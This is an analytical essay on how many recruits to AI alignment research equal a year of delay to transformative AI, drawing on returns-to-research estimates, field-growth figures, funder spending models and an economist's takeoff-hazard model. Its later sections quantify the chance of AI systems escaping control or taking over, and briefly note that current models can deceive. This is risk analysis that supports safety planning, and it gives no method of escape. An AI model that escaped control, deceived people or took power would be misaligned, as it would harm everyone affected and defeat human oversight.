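How much additional researchers help also depends on the kind of work. Soares expects that many people could usefully observe and test AI systems in parallel, but that the bottleneck is in the basic concepts. Much of the field now studies existing models. Additional researchers should help if this work is what reduces the risk, but not much if Soares is right about the bottleneck.

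### The general rate

The returns exponent λ (lambda) can represent any position between perfect stacking and none. Suppose a field of *N* people makes yearly progress proportional to *N* to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the field doubles its progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the field adds 41 per cent, and if λ is 0.1, it adds 7 per cent. Soares's 30-year example corresponds to λ = 0.

If the field stays the same size, its total progress over the *T* years until TAI is

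*N*^λ × *T*

One more year adds *N*^λ. One more researcher adds λ × *N*^(λ − 1) in each year, or λ × *N*^(λ − 1) × *T* by the time TAI arrives. Dividing the value of the year by the value of the researcher gives

exchange rate = *N* ÷ (λ*T*)

The table uses a field of 1,100 people and five years until TAI.

| λ | Recruits equal to one year | The same in researcher-years | Recruits equal to two weeks |
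|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 220 | 1,100 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 440 | 2,200 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 1,100 | 5,500 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 11,000 | 84 |

A campaign that recruits 50 people and brings TAI forward by two weeks is a net benefit if λ is above about 0.17. At λ = 1, a year of timeline is worth 110 recruits when TAI is ten years away and 370 when it is three years away.

When λ is low, the formula is inaccurate for a change as large as a whole year. At λ = 0.1, it gives 2,200 recruits to replace a lost year, but the field would need about 5,700. At λ = 0.5 the error is small: the formula gives 440, and the field would need 480.

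The rate stays the same if alignment gets harder as the field solves the easy problems, because this reduces the value of an extra year and an extra researcher by the same proportion. Diminishing returns to time itself would change it. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents with a formula in which returns diminish with both the number of agents and the time they run. If human researchers' progress grew only with the square root of the time available, every figure in the table would be half as large.

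The formula also holds λ and *N* constant, but under Amdahl's law λ falls as the field grows. If 1 per cent of the work were serial, λ would be about 0.08 for a field of 1,100 people, and a year would be worth about 2,700 recruits. If the field grows, a late year is worth more than the formula implies. Once AI systems do much of the research, *N* is no longer a count of people.

### Evidence about λ

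Nobody has measured λ for alignment research, but economists have tried to measure it for research in general. They mostly use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, in which the growth rate of technology depends on research effort raised to the power λ and on how hard new ideas have become to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted a version of this equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014. It estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, which is too large to rule out zero.

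The estimates of λ were so imprecise because research effort and productivity both grew steadily. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compiled the data, assumed that λ was 1. They also measured research effort indirectly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

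Erdil and colleagues got a much clearer result for the chess program Stockfish, estimating a λ of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. If alignment had the same λ, a year would be worth about 560 recruits. But the input was the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day, so the estimate measures the returns to more testing, not more people. The estimate for computer vision, one of four other areas of software, was very imprecise, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.0.

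*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier studies and found an average λ of around 0.2. At that value, a year is worth 1,100 recruits. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, which is the closest match to counting researchers. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists individual estimates of the exponent on research effort, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Several of the lowest come from studies of patents, and the number of patents may be a poor guide to progress.

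Part of the measured crowding may be a decline in talent. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that the average ability of American researchers fell substantially as the research sector expanded. If so, adding a researcher as good as the existing ones is worth more than a low λ implies. Someone planning a large recruitment campaign should still use the low λ, because the campaign would probably lower average ability too.

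Also, no constant λ is likely to hold for very large numbers of researchers. Trammell (2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*) points out that two teams who make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Trammell argues that the number of researchers a project can use at any time depends on the tools available, and that hardly anyone has studied how tight this limit is.

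Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar experiment. On each of its tasks, 20 agents working independently achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 achieved, which corresponds to a λ between 0.04 and 0.32 over this range. Agents that worked in teams kept improving for longer, which suggests that λ depends partly on how well people organise their work.

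Alignment differs from all of these cases in ways that could push λ in either direction. It is a small, young field with many questions nobody has tried to answer, so newcomers may duplicate less work than they would in an established science. But it also has no agreed measure of progress and, if Soares is right, few problems ready to be divided up. A λ between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a sensible guess for the field as a whole. The upper end seems more plausible for experiments on existing models than for theory. With 1,100 people and five years left, this range makes a year worth between 440 and 1,100 recruits.

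## How growth of the field changes the value of early recruits

The rates above assume that the field stays the same size until TAI. If it grows, an early recruit may bring in other people, who bring in still others, so the recruit is worth more than their own research. But a growing field is largest just before TAI, so an extra year then is also worth more, and this second effect is larger than the first.

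### Fifty people and fifteen years

Suppose the field has *N*₀ people now and grows at a rate *g* for the *T* years until TAI, so that after *t* years it has *N*₀e^(*gt*) people. Suppose also, for now, that doubling the people doubles the progress, so we can measure progress in researcher-years.

A recruit who works until TAI and has no effect on anyone else's career adds *T* researcher-years. A fully compounding recruit brings in new people as fast as the rest of the field does, and those people do the same. After *t* years, that one recruit has become e^(*gt*) people. Adding up all their work until TAI gives

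(e^(*gT*) − 1) ÷ *g*

researcher-years. This total is the recruit's field-growth multiplier. One more year at the end goes to the whole field at its final size, so it is worth

*N*₀e^(*gT*)

researcher-years.

Take a field of 50 people, a growth rate of 0.25 and 15 years until TAI. The field ends up with 2,126 people, so an extra year is worth 2,126 researcher-years. A recruit who doesn't compound adds 15, which makes the year equal to about 142 of them. A fully compounding recruit adds 166, which makes it equal to about 13. (These are marginal rates. Over a whole extra year the field would keep growing, and the figures become 161 and 15.)

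The second number is so small because a field of 50 growing at this rate gains only 12.5 people a year. One new recruit therefore puts it about 29 days ahead of schedule, and it stays 29 days ahead if all growth comes from existing members. Twelve or thirteen such recruits put it a year ahead, which is nearly the same as delaying TAI by a year.

For the same reason, the returns exponent λ matters less here than one might expect. With λ between 0.2 and 0.5, a year is worth 15 to 24 fully compounding recruits instead of 13. The equivalent number of recruits who don't compound falls from 142 to about 94–111, because they join while the field is small and each person counts for more.

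If the field had stayed at 50 people, a year would have been worth only 3.3 recruits. Growth therefore makes a year worth more recruits, even when every recruit compounds fully, because the extra year comes when the field is largest, while a recruit's contribution is spread over the whole period. With 1,100 people, five years left and growth of 21 per cent a year, a year is worth about 570 recruits who don't compound or 340 who do, compared with 220 in a field that doesn't grow. Compounding raises a recruit's contribution only from 5 researcher-years to 8, because five years gives it little time to build up.

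### Do recruits compound?

Real recruits probably fall between these extremes. The same formula covers them with the recruit's own growth rate in place of *g*. That rate is how fast they and their successors bring in people who would not have joined otherwise, minus how fast those people leave. The table varies only this rate, for a field of 50 people that grows at 0.25 per year for 15 years.

| Recruit's own growth rate | Researcher-years added | Recruits equal to one year |
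|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 166 | 13 |
| 0.125 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 95 |
| 0 | 15 | 142 |
| −0.05 | 11 | 201 |

If half of the field's growth would have happened without its existing members, an early recruit is worth almost three quarters less. The recruit's value therefore depends heavily on what causes the growth.

Mentoring is one limit on the field's growth today. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field has too few senior people to supervise the juniors who want to join. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

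A junior recruit uses up mentoring for some years before supplying any. Someone who joined a decade ago has had time to become one of the senior people the field now lacks, and the value of recruiting them may have compounded a lot, while a recruit who joins three years before TAI may never supervise anyone. The exception is a recruit who arrives with management experience, since 80,000 Hours thinks a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher.

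The number of jobs is another limit. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on 25 interviews, mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. With that many suitable applicants, one more recruit is very likely to be replaceable. Yet some posts stay empty for months, so either employers are too cautious or applicants lack something the employers need. Most of the job-seekers in the sample got in touch after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had more trouble finding work than most applicants.

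The same interviews suggest that many people now come to the field without anyone in it recruiting them. Five interviewees pointed to public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. If events like these would have made the field grow at the same rate anyway, recruiting someone early doesn't bring in more people later, but the field still ends up just as large. In that case, a year is worth 142 recruits.

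An early delay is worth less if the field's growth depends on AI progress. If newcomers join because they have seen what the latest models can do, slowing AI down now slows recruitment too. In the example, a year's pause at the start then adds only 50 person-years of work, less than a third of what one fully compounding recruit adds.

Some recruits also leave, including for jobs that make AI more capable. If 5 per cent leave each year and recruits bring in nobody else, each recruit adds an average of 11 researcher-years instead of 15. On the earlier assumption that all capabilities researchers contribute equally, one recruit who moves to capabilities research for ten years brings TAI forward by only about three hours, so a field of 2,126 people loses less than one researcher-year. A recruit who founds a leading AI company could do far more damage.

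In the field's first years, when hardly anyone outside it was thinking about the problem, a large part of its growth probably came from its members. That is much less likely now. For the field of 50, a growth rate of 0.05 to 0.125 per recruit seems a reasonable guess and would make a year worth roughly 50 to 95 recruits.

### Measured growth

The example's rate of 0.25 compounds to 28 per cent over a full year, which is also McAleese's 2022 estimate of the annual growth in technical researchers since 2000. McAleese had no head counts for most of those years, so assumed that each organisation's staff had risen in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. The estimate also leaves out organisations that had closed, which makes the early field look too small and its growth too fast. But Benjamin Todd, whom McAleese cites, estimated similar growth for the field, from about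 30 people in 2017 to 100 in 2022, or 27 per cent a year.

McAleese's newer data, which include some closed organisations, give annual growth of 21 per cent for technical staff, the figure used above, and 24 per cent for technical organisations. Over 15 years, a field grows 17-fold at 21 per cent a year and 41-fold at 28 per cent. For non-technical work, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 30 per cent, but it fits the data with a straight line. A straight line means the field adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time and the 30 per cent is a poor basis for a forecast.

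A commenter on the same analysis thought capabilities research was growing faster than safety research, at perhaps 30 to 40 per cent a year. They pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If that is right, the safety field is growing but shrinking as a share of AI research.

None of these rates measures how much of the growth came from earlier recruits. Training programmes publish outcomes for their participants, but selection skews them. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded an organisation. Many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so the people they admit would often have entered the field anyway. A better test would compare applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it.

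The 80 per cent is also unlikely to hold for new programmes. Fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while a field of 1,100 that grows by 21 per cent adds about 230 jobs. Some people attend more than one fellowship, others find work that the count of 1,100 leaves out, and some jobs open up when people leave. Even so, the field would have to grow much faster for most of these graduates to find jobs in it.

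### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed estimates of what field-building produces come from models that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains how they work for student programs. The models measure output in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

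The simplest version of the model assumes a $200,000 programme for ten students, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. That comes to 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total. The full model adjusts for ability, career path and how relevant the student's research would have been without the programme. Finally, it allows for lower productivity early in a career and for people who leave AI, and it discounts later research by 20 per cent a year. The table gives the benefit before and after this last step.

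| Programme | Cost | Research years before | Research years after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 980 | 50 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 900 | 17 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 340 | 6.4 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 3,100 | 43 |

The model uses a discount rate to account for the field's growth. New research topics often grow exponentially at first, so someone who works on one early can attract others to it. The Center argues that if interpretability research had started a year earlier, it might now have 20 per cent more people. At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, a research year eight years from now is worth a sixth of one today. Someone who thinks that better models and concepts make research 20 per cent more valuable each year would count that later year as worth 4.3 of today's,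 about 26 times the discounted value. This disagreement hardly changes the ranking of the student programmes, except for the student group, which includes PhD students who start work sooner. It greatly affects the choice between students and established researchers.

The model has no separate term for the people whom participants later recruit, so it may undervalue programmes whose graduates become organisers or mentors. Its other weakness is the relevance scores, which mostly reflect the Center's opinions. According to the post, the results could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views about relevance. A commenter asked which inputs came from participants' feedback and which from the Center's views, and the post doesn't separate them.

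These research years also can't be used directly in the exchange rate. In the model, paying one exceptional scientist to do relevant work for a year produces 84 research years, because the scientist has ten times the average ability and the topic has ten times the standard relevance. In a companion model for professionals, a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produces 150 research years, based on a guess that the event would slightly shift what many people work on for many years.

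### When to recruit and when to do research

If recruits bring in more recruits, people already in the field have to decide how to divide their time between research and recruiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that growth should come first. Work on a distant risk may turn out to address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. New people, money and influence are more flexible. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth had ten times as much value.

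Ord also thought that an early hour of movement-building could produce a hundred hours of work later. That is plausible if recruits go on to recruit others and growth doesn't slow. If everyone in the field of 50 spent a quarter of their time on recruiting, a year of full-time recruiting would bring in one person, who would add 166 researcher-years. But Ord expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

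One person replied in 2014 that a movement needs something to gather around, and that talk about research attracts people who like to talk, so it takes interesting research to attract people who want to do research. Ord had made a similar point about credibility and fundraising. Early research may therefore be one of the better ways to recruit. Toby Tremlett reopened the discussion in January 2026 and asked whether the past decade should have had more community growth and less research. One respondent thought so because the field still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced.

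Michael Dickens modelled how quickly donors should spend a fixed fund on safety research. The donors decide once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, they can spend what is left on other good things; otherwise everyone dies. With a median AGI date of 2050, they should spend at most about 3 per cent of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, they should spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade, and with a median a century away, nothing for 50 years.

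A commenter asked what would happen if the scarce resource were people. Dickens tried a version in which the field had 1 per cent of the capacity it needed and capacity-building earned a return of 20 per cent. The best plan was to do nothing except build capacity until 2050. Dickens wasn't sure this was the right way to model people, because people, unlike money, can do research this year and again next year. The result also depends on the 20 per cent return lasting for decades, which would make the field more than 200 times as large.

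### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more elaborate model in 2022. A single funder divides its money between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their default inputs, the yearly changes in money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) are

change in *M* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

change in *R* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

change in *I* = *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25*I*

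Here *x* is spending on research, *y* is spending on influence and *r* is the return on the fund, which starts at 20 per cent and falls towards 8.5 per cent. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the research budget produces only 23 per cent more research. Research loses 3 per cent of its value each year, and influence loses about half its value in three years. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete for influence, until influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

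Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the probability that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the highest average probability of this across all the possible dates of AGI.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent if AGI is close and safety is hard. They estimated actual spending at 3 per cent or less. In most cases, the best plan raised the probability of success by only 5 to 15 per cent, in relative terms, compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year. The gain reached nearly 40 per cent when the median date for AGI was 2030.

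In a second version of the model, which is closer to recruitment, the funder has a stock of capacity that includes people, skills and trust. The stock grows by 40 per cent a year at first and by 20 per cent later, unless the funder uses it up on work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3 per cent of the stock a year at first. The heaviest use comes after the single most likely date of AGI. One commenter found this so strange that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

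The logic is sound, though. Waiting a year makes the stock larger but risks AGI arriving first. If the stock grows by 21 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI in that year is below about 17 per cent. If it grows by 10 per cent, the threshold is 9 per cent. The strange result comes from assuming that the stock keeps growing so quickly.

Other objections are harder to answer. A commenter who had studied the problem as a game between several funders thought the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable. One result seemed to depend on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the error didn't affect the main results, which left out the part of the model that contained it. Another commenter suspected that funders were already paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, in which case a larger budget would achieve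 little or even do harm.

The model's estimate of the available money also soon became outdated. It started from $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt a few weeks later. Neither Dickens nor Cook and Corlouer let spending change the date of AGI, so their models can't be used to estimate what a delay is worth.

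### Shorter timelines

The dates in these models now look too late. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert put roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the leading researchers put it at 2050. Dickens also used 2050, and only the earliest of Cook and Corlouer's three medians was before 2040. According to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 in five years. Ord's median for TAI is now 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he couldn't rule out TAI within nine months.

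Ord still thinks it makes sense to start fields and movements that take years to pay off. He puts the chance of TAI in the next five years at about one in five, or 4 per cent a year, well below the 17 per cent threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the chance were constant, it would be about 16 per cent a year. Waiting would then roughly break even if capacity grows by 21 per cent a year, but would be a mistake if it grows by 10 per cent.

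Uncertainty about when TAI will arrive raises the expected value of recruits whose contribution compounds, because they add much more if it arrives late. At 21 per cent growth, such a recruit adds 8 researcher-years if TAI is five years away, 30 if it is ten and 86 if it is fifteen. Even odds on five and fifteen years give an average of 47, compared with 30 if TAI were certain to arrive in ten. But most of that average comes from the fifteen-year case, so it depends on the field still growing at that rate a decade from now.

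## How a month of delay changes the risk of catastrophe

Counting researcher-years includes the work done during a delay but not the risk that the delay itself can add. If AI companies already have systems that might escape control, delaying the next generation by a month means another month in which the current one could escape. But what researchers learn in that month makes every later system safer. The delay lowers the overall risk only if this benefit is larger than the added risk.

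The economist Li Gan models both effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers only the takeoff period, which starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine learning engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. TAI is a separate milestone that would probably arrive between them.

### The takeoff model

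An AI company's main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Gan assumes that each company's compute doubles every six months. The company divides it between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50 per cent, safety gets 5 per cent and customers get 45 per cent. (Gan discusses who should give up compute for safety in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).)

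Capability is an index, *F*, that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at this speed:

growth of *F* per month = research productivity at *F* × √(research share × compute)

Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute only doubles it. Research productivity rises tenfold from the start of the index to the end because better models help more with the research, so progress accelerates. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the index takes about 15 of them.

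If a company halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent, its takeoff period grows from 18 months to only 22.1. The delay is small because the company reaches each level of capability later, when it owns more chips.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which starts at zero and grows by 0.086 a month when safety gets 5 per cent of compute. This knowledge multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*). A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts later danger by almost two thirds, because e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. A second year cuts the remaining danger by almost two thirds again.

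The danger itself has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accrues for every month the system is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues for every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. With *h*(*F*) for state hazard and *k*(*F*) for step hazard,

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × growth of *F* per month] × e^(−*S*)

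If a company pauses capability research, the step hazard stops. The state hazard continues at the level where the company paused, and it falls gradually as safety researchers learn more.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff period. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11 per cent here, slightly less than 12 because a catastrophe can happen only once. In Gan's main scenario, *H* is 1.39 at full speed, which makes the probability 75 per cent. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when capability passes through the second half of the index.

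### What a month is worth

The value of a month is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when a company slows its research just enough to finish one month later. Gan calculates it from the opposite change, a small increase in the research share *x*. The increase adds some hazard and saves some time, and dividing one by the other gives the hazard per month:

*V* = *H*′(*x*) ÷ *τ*(*x*)

Here *H*′(*x*) is the rate at which cumulative hazard rises with the research share, and *τ*(*x*) is the rate at which the takeoff period shortens. At a research share of 50 per cent, one more percentage point of research shortens the takeoff period by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to the cumulative hazard. *V* is therefore about 8.3 per cent a month.

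A month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, not the probability of catastrophe itself. If that probability starts at 75 per cent, it falls to about 73 per cent, a reduction of about 2 percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms.

The 8.3 is the difference between two larger numbers. The extra knowledge from a month's delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 per cent, while the extra exposure to dangerous systems raises it by 2.6 per cent. (The figures don't quite match because of rounding.)

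*V* is negative whenever the extra exposure from a delay adds more risk than the extra knowledge removes. Suppose the state hazard is always 1 per cent a month and safety researchers learn nothing. The cumulative hazard is 0.18 over an 18-month takeoff period and 0.24 over a 24-month one, so slowing down raises the probability of catastrophe from 16 to 21 per cent. The step hazard is the same in both cases, because the company passes through the same capability levels and learns nothing that would make them safer. In Gan's scenario, with a 75 per cent risk at full speed but no safety learning, *V* would be −2.6 per cent, and each month of delay would add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

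Learning is necessary for a positive *V* but isn't always enough. If the state hazard is the same at every capability level and there is no step hazard, *V* is negative even when safety researchers make steady progress. Their progress makes each later month safer, but it would do so just as quickly at full speed, and slowing down adds months of risk at the end. Delay helps when the worst danger comes from reaching new levels of capability, because researchers can learn more before the company gets there.

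The length of the takeoff period matters for the same reason. A month is worth less in a short takeoff, even though there is less time to do anything. If 75 per cent of risk falls within nine months, each month near a dangerous system is worse, and the added risk from exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. The gain from knowledge hardly changes, so *V* at full speed falls to about 4.6 per cent. For a takeoff of 36 months, it is 10.4 per cent.

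### Where the numbers come from

None of these figures is a measurement. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One proposal is for independent assessors to estimate the risk from each AI company and for the government to cap it. The group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, but made up some assessments "for the sake of example". In the example, the cap reduces the probability of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 per cent to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China.

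Gan uses the 40 per cent to work out how productive safety research is, assuming that the cap has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Such a pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent if the rate of learning were 0.086 a month. The cap that the AI Futures Project described differs from this pause because it would let companies advance, but only when they could show it was safe.

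*V* is very sensitive to this step. If the group had written 60 per cent instead of 40, *V* at full speed would be about 2 per cent a month, and at 67 per cent it would be about zero. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, and Gan treats that uncertainty separately in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

The overall level of risk is easier to adjust for. Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI this century, and lowers the risk under the cap from 40 to 10 per cent so that the cap still removes the same share of the hazard. *V* falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and a month of delay lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. A month still removes about 6 per cent of the cumulative hazard, so someone who thinks the risk is much lower than 75 per cent can keep that proportion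 and scale down the percentage points.

### More safety research or more time

The model also allows a trade between time and effort. A company can learn faster by giving safety a larger share of its compute, *s*. The learning rate is then multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent multiplies the learning rate by 1.62. In 18 months, researchers then learn as much as they would have in 29 months at the old share, a gain of about 11 months.

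It isn't worth 11 months when measured by hazard, because the risk depends on when the knowledge arrives and what the company is doing in the meantime. The table shows the results of applying Gan's equations to several plans. All but the first end with the same amount of safety knowledge. In the plans with a pause, compute is assumed to stop growing until research resumes, as in Gan's 12-month pause.

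| Plan | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full speed, 5 per cent safety share | 18 | 75% |
| 25 per cent safety share, same research | 18 | 46% |
| Slower research throughout | 29 | 49% |
| 11-month pause at the start | 29 | 42% |
| 11-month pause halfway up the capability index | 29 | 68% |
| 11-month pause nine tenths of the way up | 29 | 98% |

The early pause works best because all the extra knowledge arrives before the dangerous period begins, and the systems in use during the pause are the weakest. With a larger safety share, the extra knowledge builds up gradually, so the first months of the dangerous period are hardly safer than they would have been otherwise. Slowing research throughout has the same drawback and also adds exposure to risk at every capability level.

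The last row looks absurd, and it comes from a questionable assumption. Gan supposes that state hazard makes up half of the danger at every level of capability. At full speed, a company passes through the top tenth of the index in about ten days. State hazard can supply half of the danger in so short a time only if it is very high, so it rises from about 0.2 per cent a month at the start of the takeoff period to about 60 per cent a month at the end. Stopping just below the top means facing nearly that hazard for most of a year. The model includes no further danger once the company reaches the top. Gan justifies this by arguing that a system that capable, if it is still under control, could help to align its successors.

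A real company that paused near the top could take its most dangerous system out of use, which would remove much of the state hazard. The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite timing from the one that does best in the table. It thinks slowing down matters most late in takeoff, when time is much more valuable because capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan's model leaves out this advantage because its rate of learning is the same at every capability level. The table is good evidence that the timing of a delay can matter more than its length, but weak evidence about which timing is best.

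The model includes compute but not researchers. To get an exchange rate, suppose that adding people speeds up learning in the same way as adding compute. Near the 5 per cent share, 1 per cent more safety compute raises the learning rate by 0.25 per cent. This gives a returns exponent λ of 0.25, within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 suggested above for the whole field.

In a field of 1,100, one recruit who works through all 18 months would then lower the risk by about 100 microdooms. One month of slower research would be worth about 195 such recruits, and a year at that rate about 2,300. If the delay is instead a pause at the start, a year would be worth about 3,300. The earlier formula, which counts only research, gives 2,900 for the same λ and 18 months.

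These rates are much higher than the 440 to 1,100 recruits estimated earlier for a TAI date five years away, mainly because each recruit has only 18 months to contribute. At the first rate, a campaign that recruits 50 people offsets the harm of shortening the takeoff period by about eight days, so it does more harm than good if it shortens the period by two weeks. Starting the takeoff period two weeks earlier without shortening it would do slightly more harm still, because it removes time before the most dangerous systems exist, which is closer to giving up part of a pause at the start.

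### When companies respond

The 46 per cent in the table assumes that companies keep their research share at 50 per cent when they spend more on safety, but Gan expects them to speed up. In the main version of the model, three competing companies each choose their own research share. With a compulsory safety share of 25 per cent, they spend less on serving customers and put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research. The takeoff period shrinks to about 16 months and the risk is 53.6 per cent. Racing therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the extra safety work.

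A month of delay is worth more as the companies put more into research, and each company speeds up until that value is high enough to stop it going any faster. A company that delays by a month loses a little by waiting longer for its profits and a lot by becoming less likely to win the market. It also considers only a third of the hazard its delay removes, because the three companies share the danger. Together, these mean that a company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by more than 8.3 per cent. If the companies had to move together, delay wouldn't put any of them behind in the race, and they would accept another month whenever it lowered the hazard by more than 0.25 per cent.

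Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the 8.3 per cent threshold equal the value of a month at full speed. The match therefore isn't evidence that real companies have weighed the danger and settled on 50 per cent.

A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, stretch the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the risk to 5.8 per cent. Adding a 25 per cent safety share to a common rule would lower the risk slightly further, to 4.1 per cent. The same increase in safety spending without a rule on speed leaves the risk at 53.6 per cent, so in this model nearly all the improvement comes from the rule on speed.

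The first months of delay lower the risk the most. Among common rules that add at most 12 months, the best one gives research 7.7 per cent of compute and lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, or by more than 2 percentage points a month. The next 39 months lower it by about 1 point a month on average. When the takeoff period is already 69 months long, another month lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a point.

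These are months of delay for the whole industry. If only one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. A safety campaign that persuades one company to hold back therefore reduces the risk much less than you would expect from the length of that company's delay.

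A similar problem arises between countries. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it can no longer copy the leader's new ideas. Some rules that make the leader's own AI safer raise the risk for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the rival, racing with less safety knowledge, can catch up at a high level of capability. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this added risk.

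### What forecasters and developers expect from a year

Several people who work on AI have also said directly how much they think an extra year or more would help. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is one of the more optimistic. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time to work on alignment. He gave no probabilities.

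The argument for this view is that today's models are worth studying. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent later failures would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to understand. If this is right, a year's delay in 2023 would have been worth much less than one now, even if the field had been the same size. The argument also counts against Gan's constant rate of learning, at least over periods longer than the takeoff.

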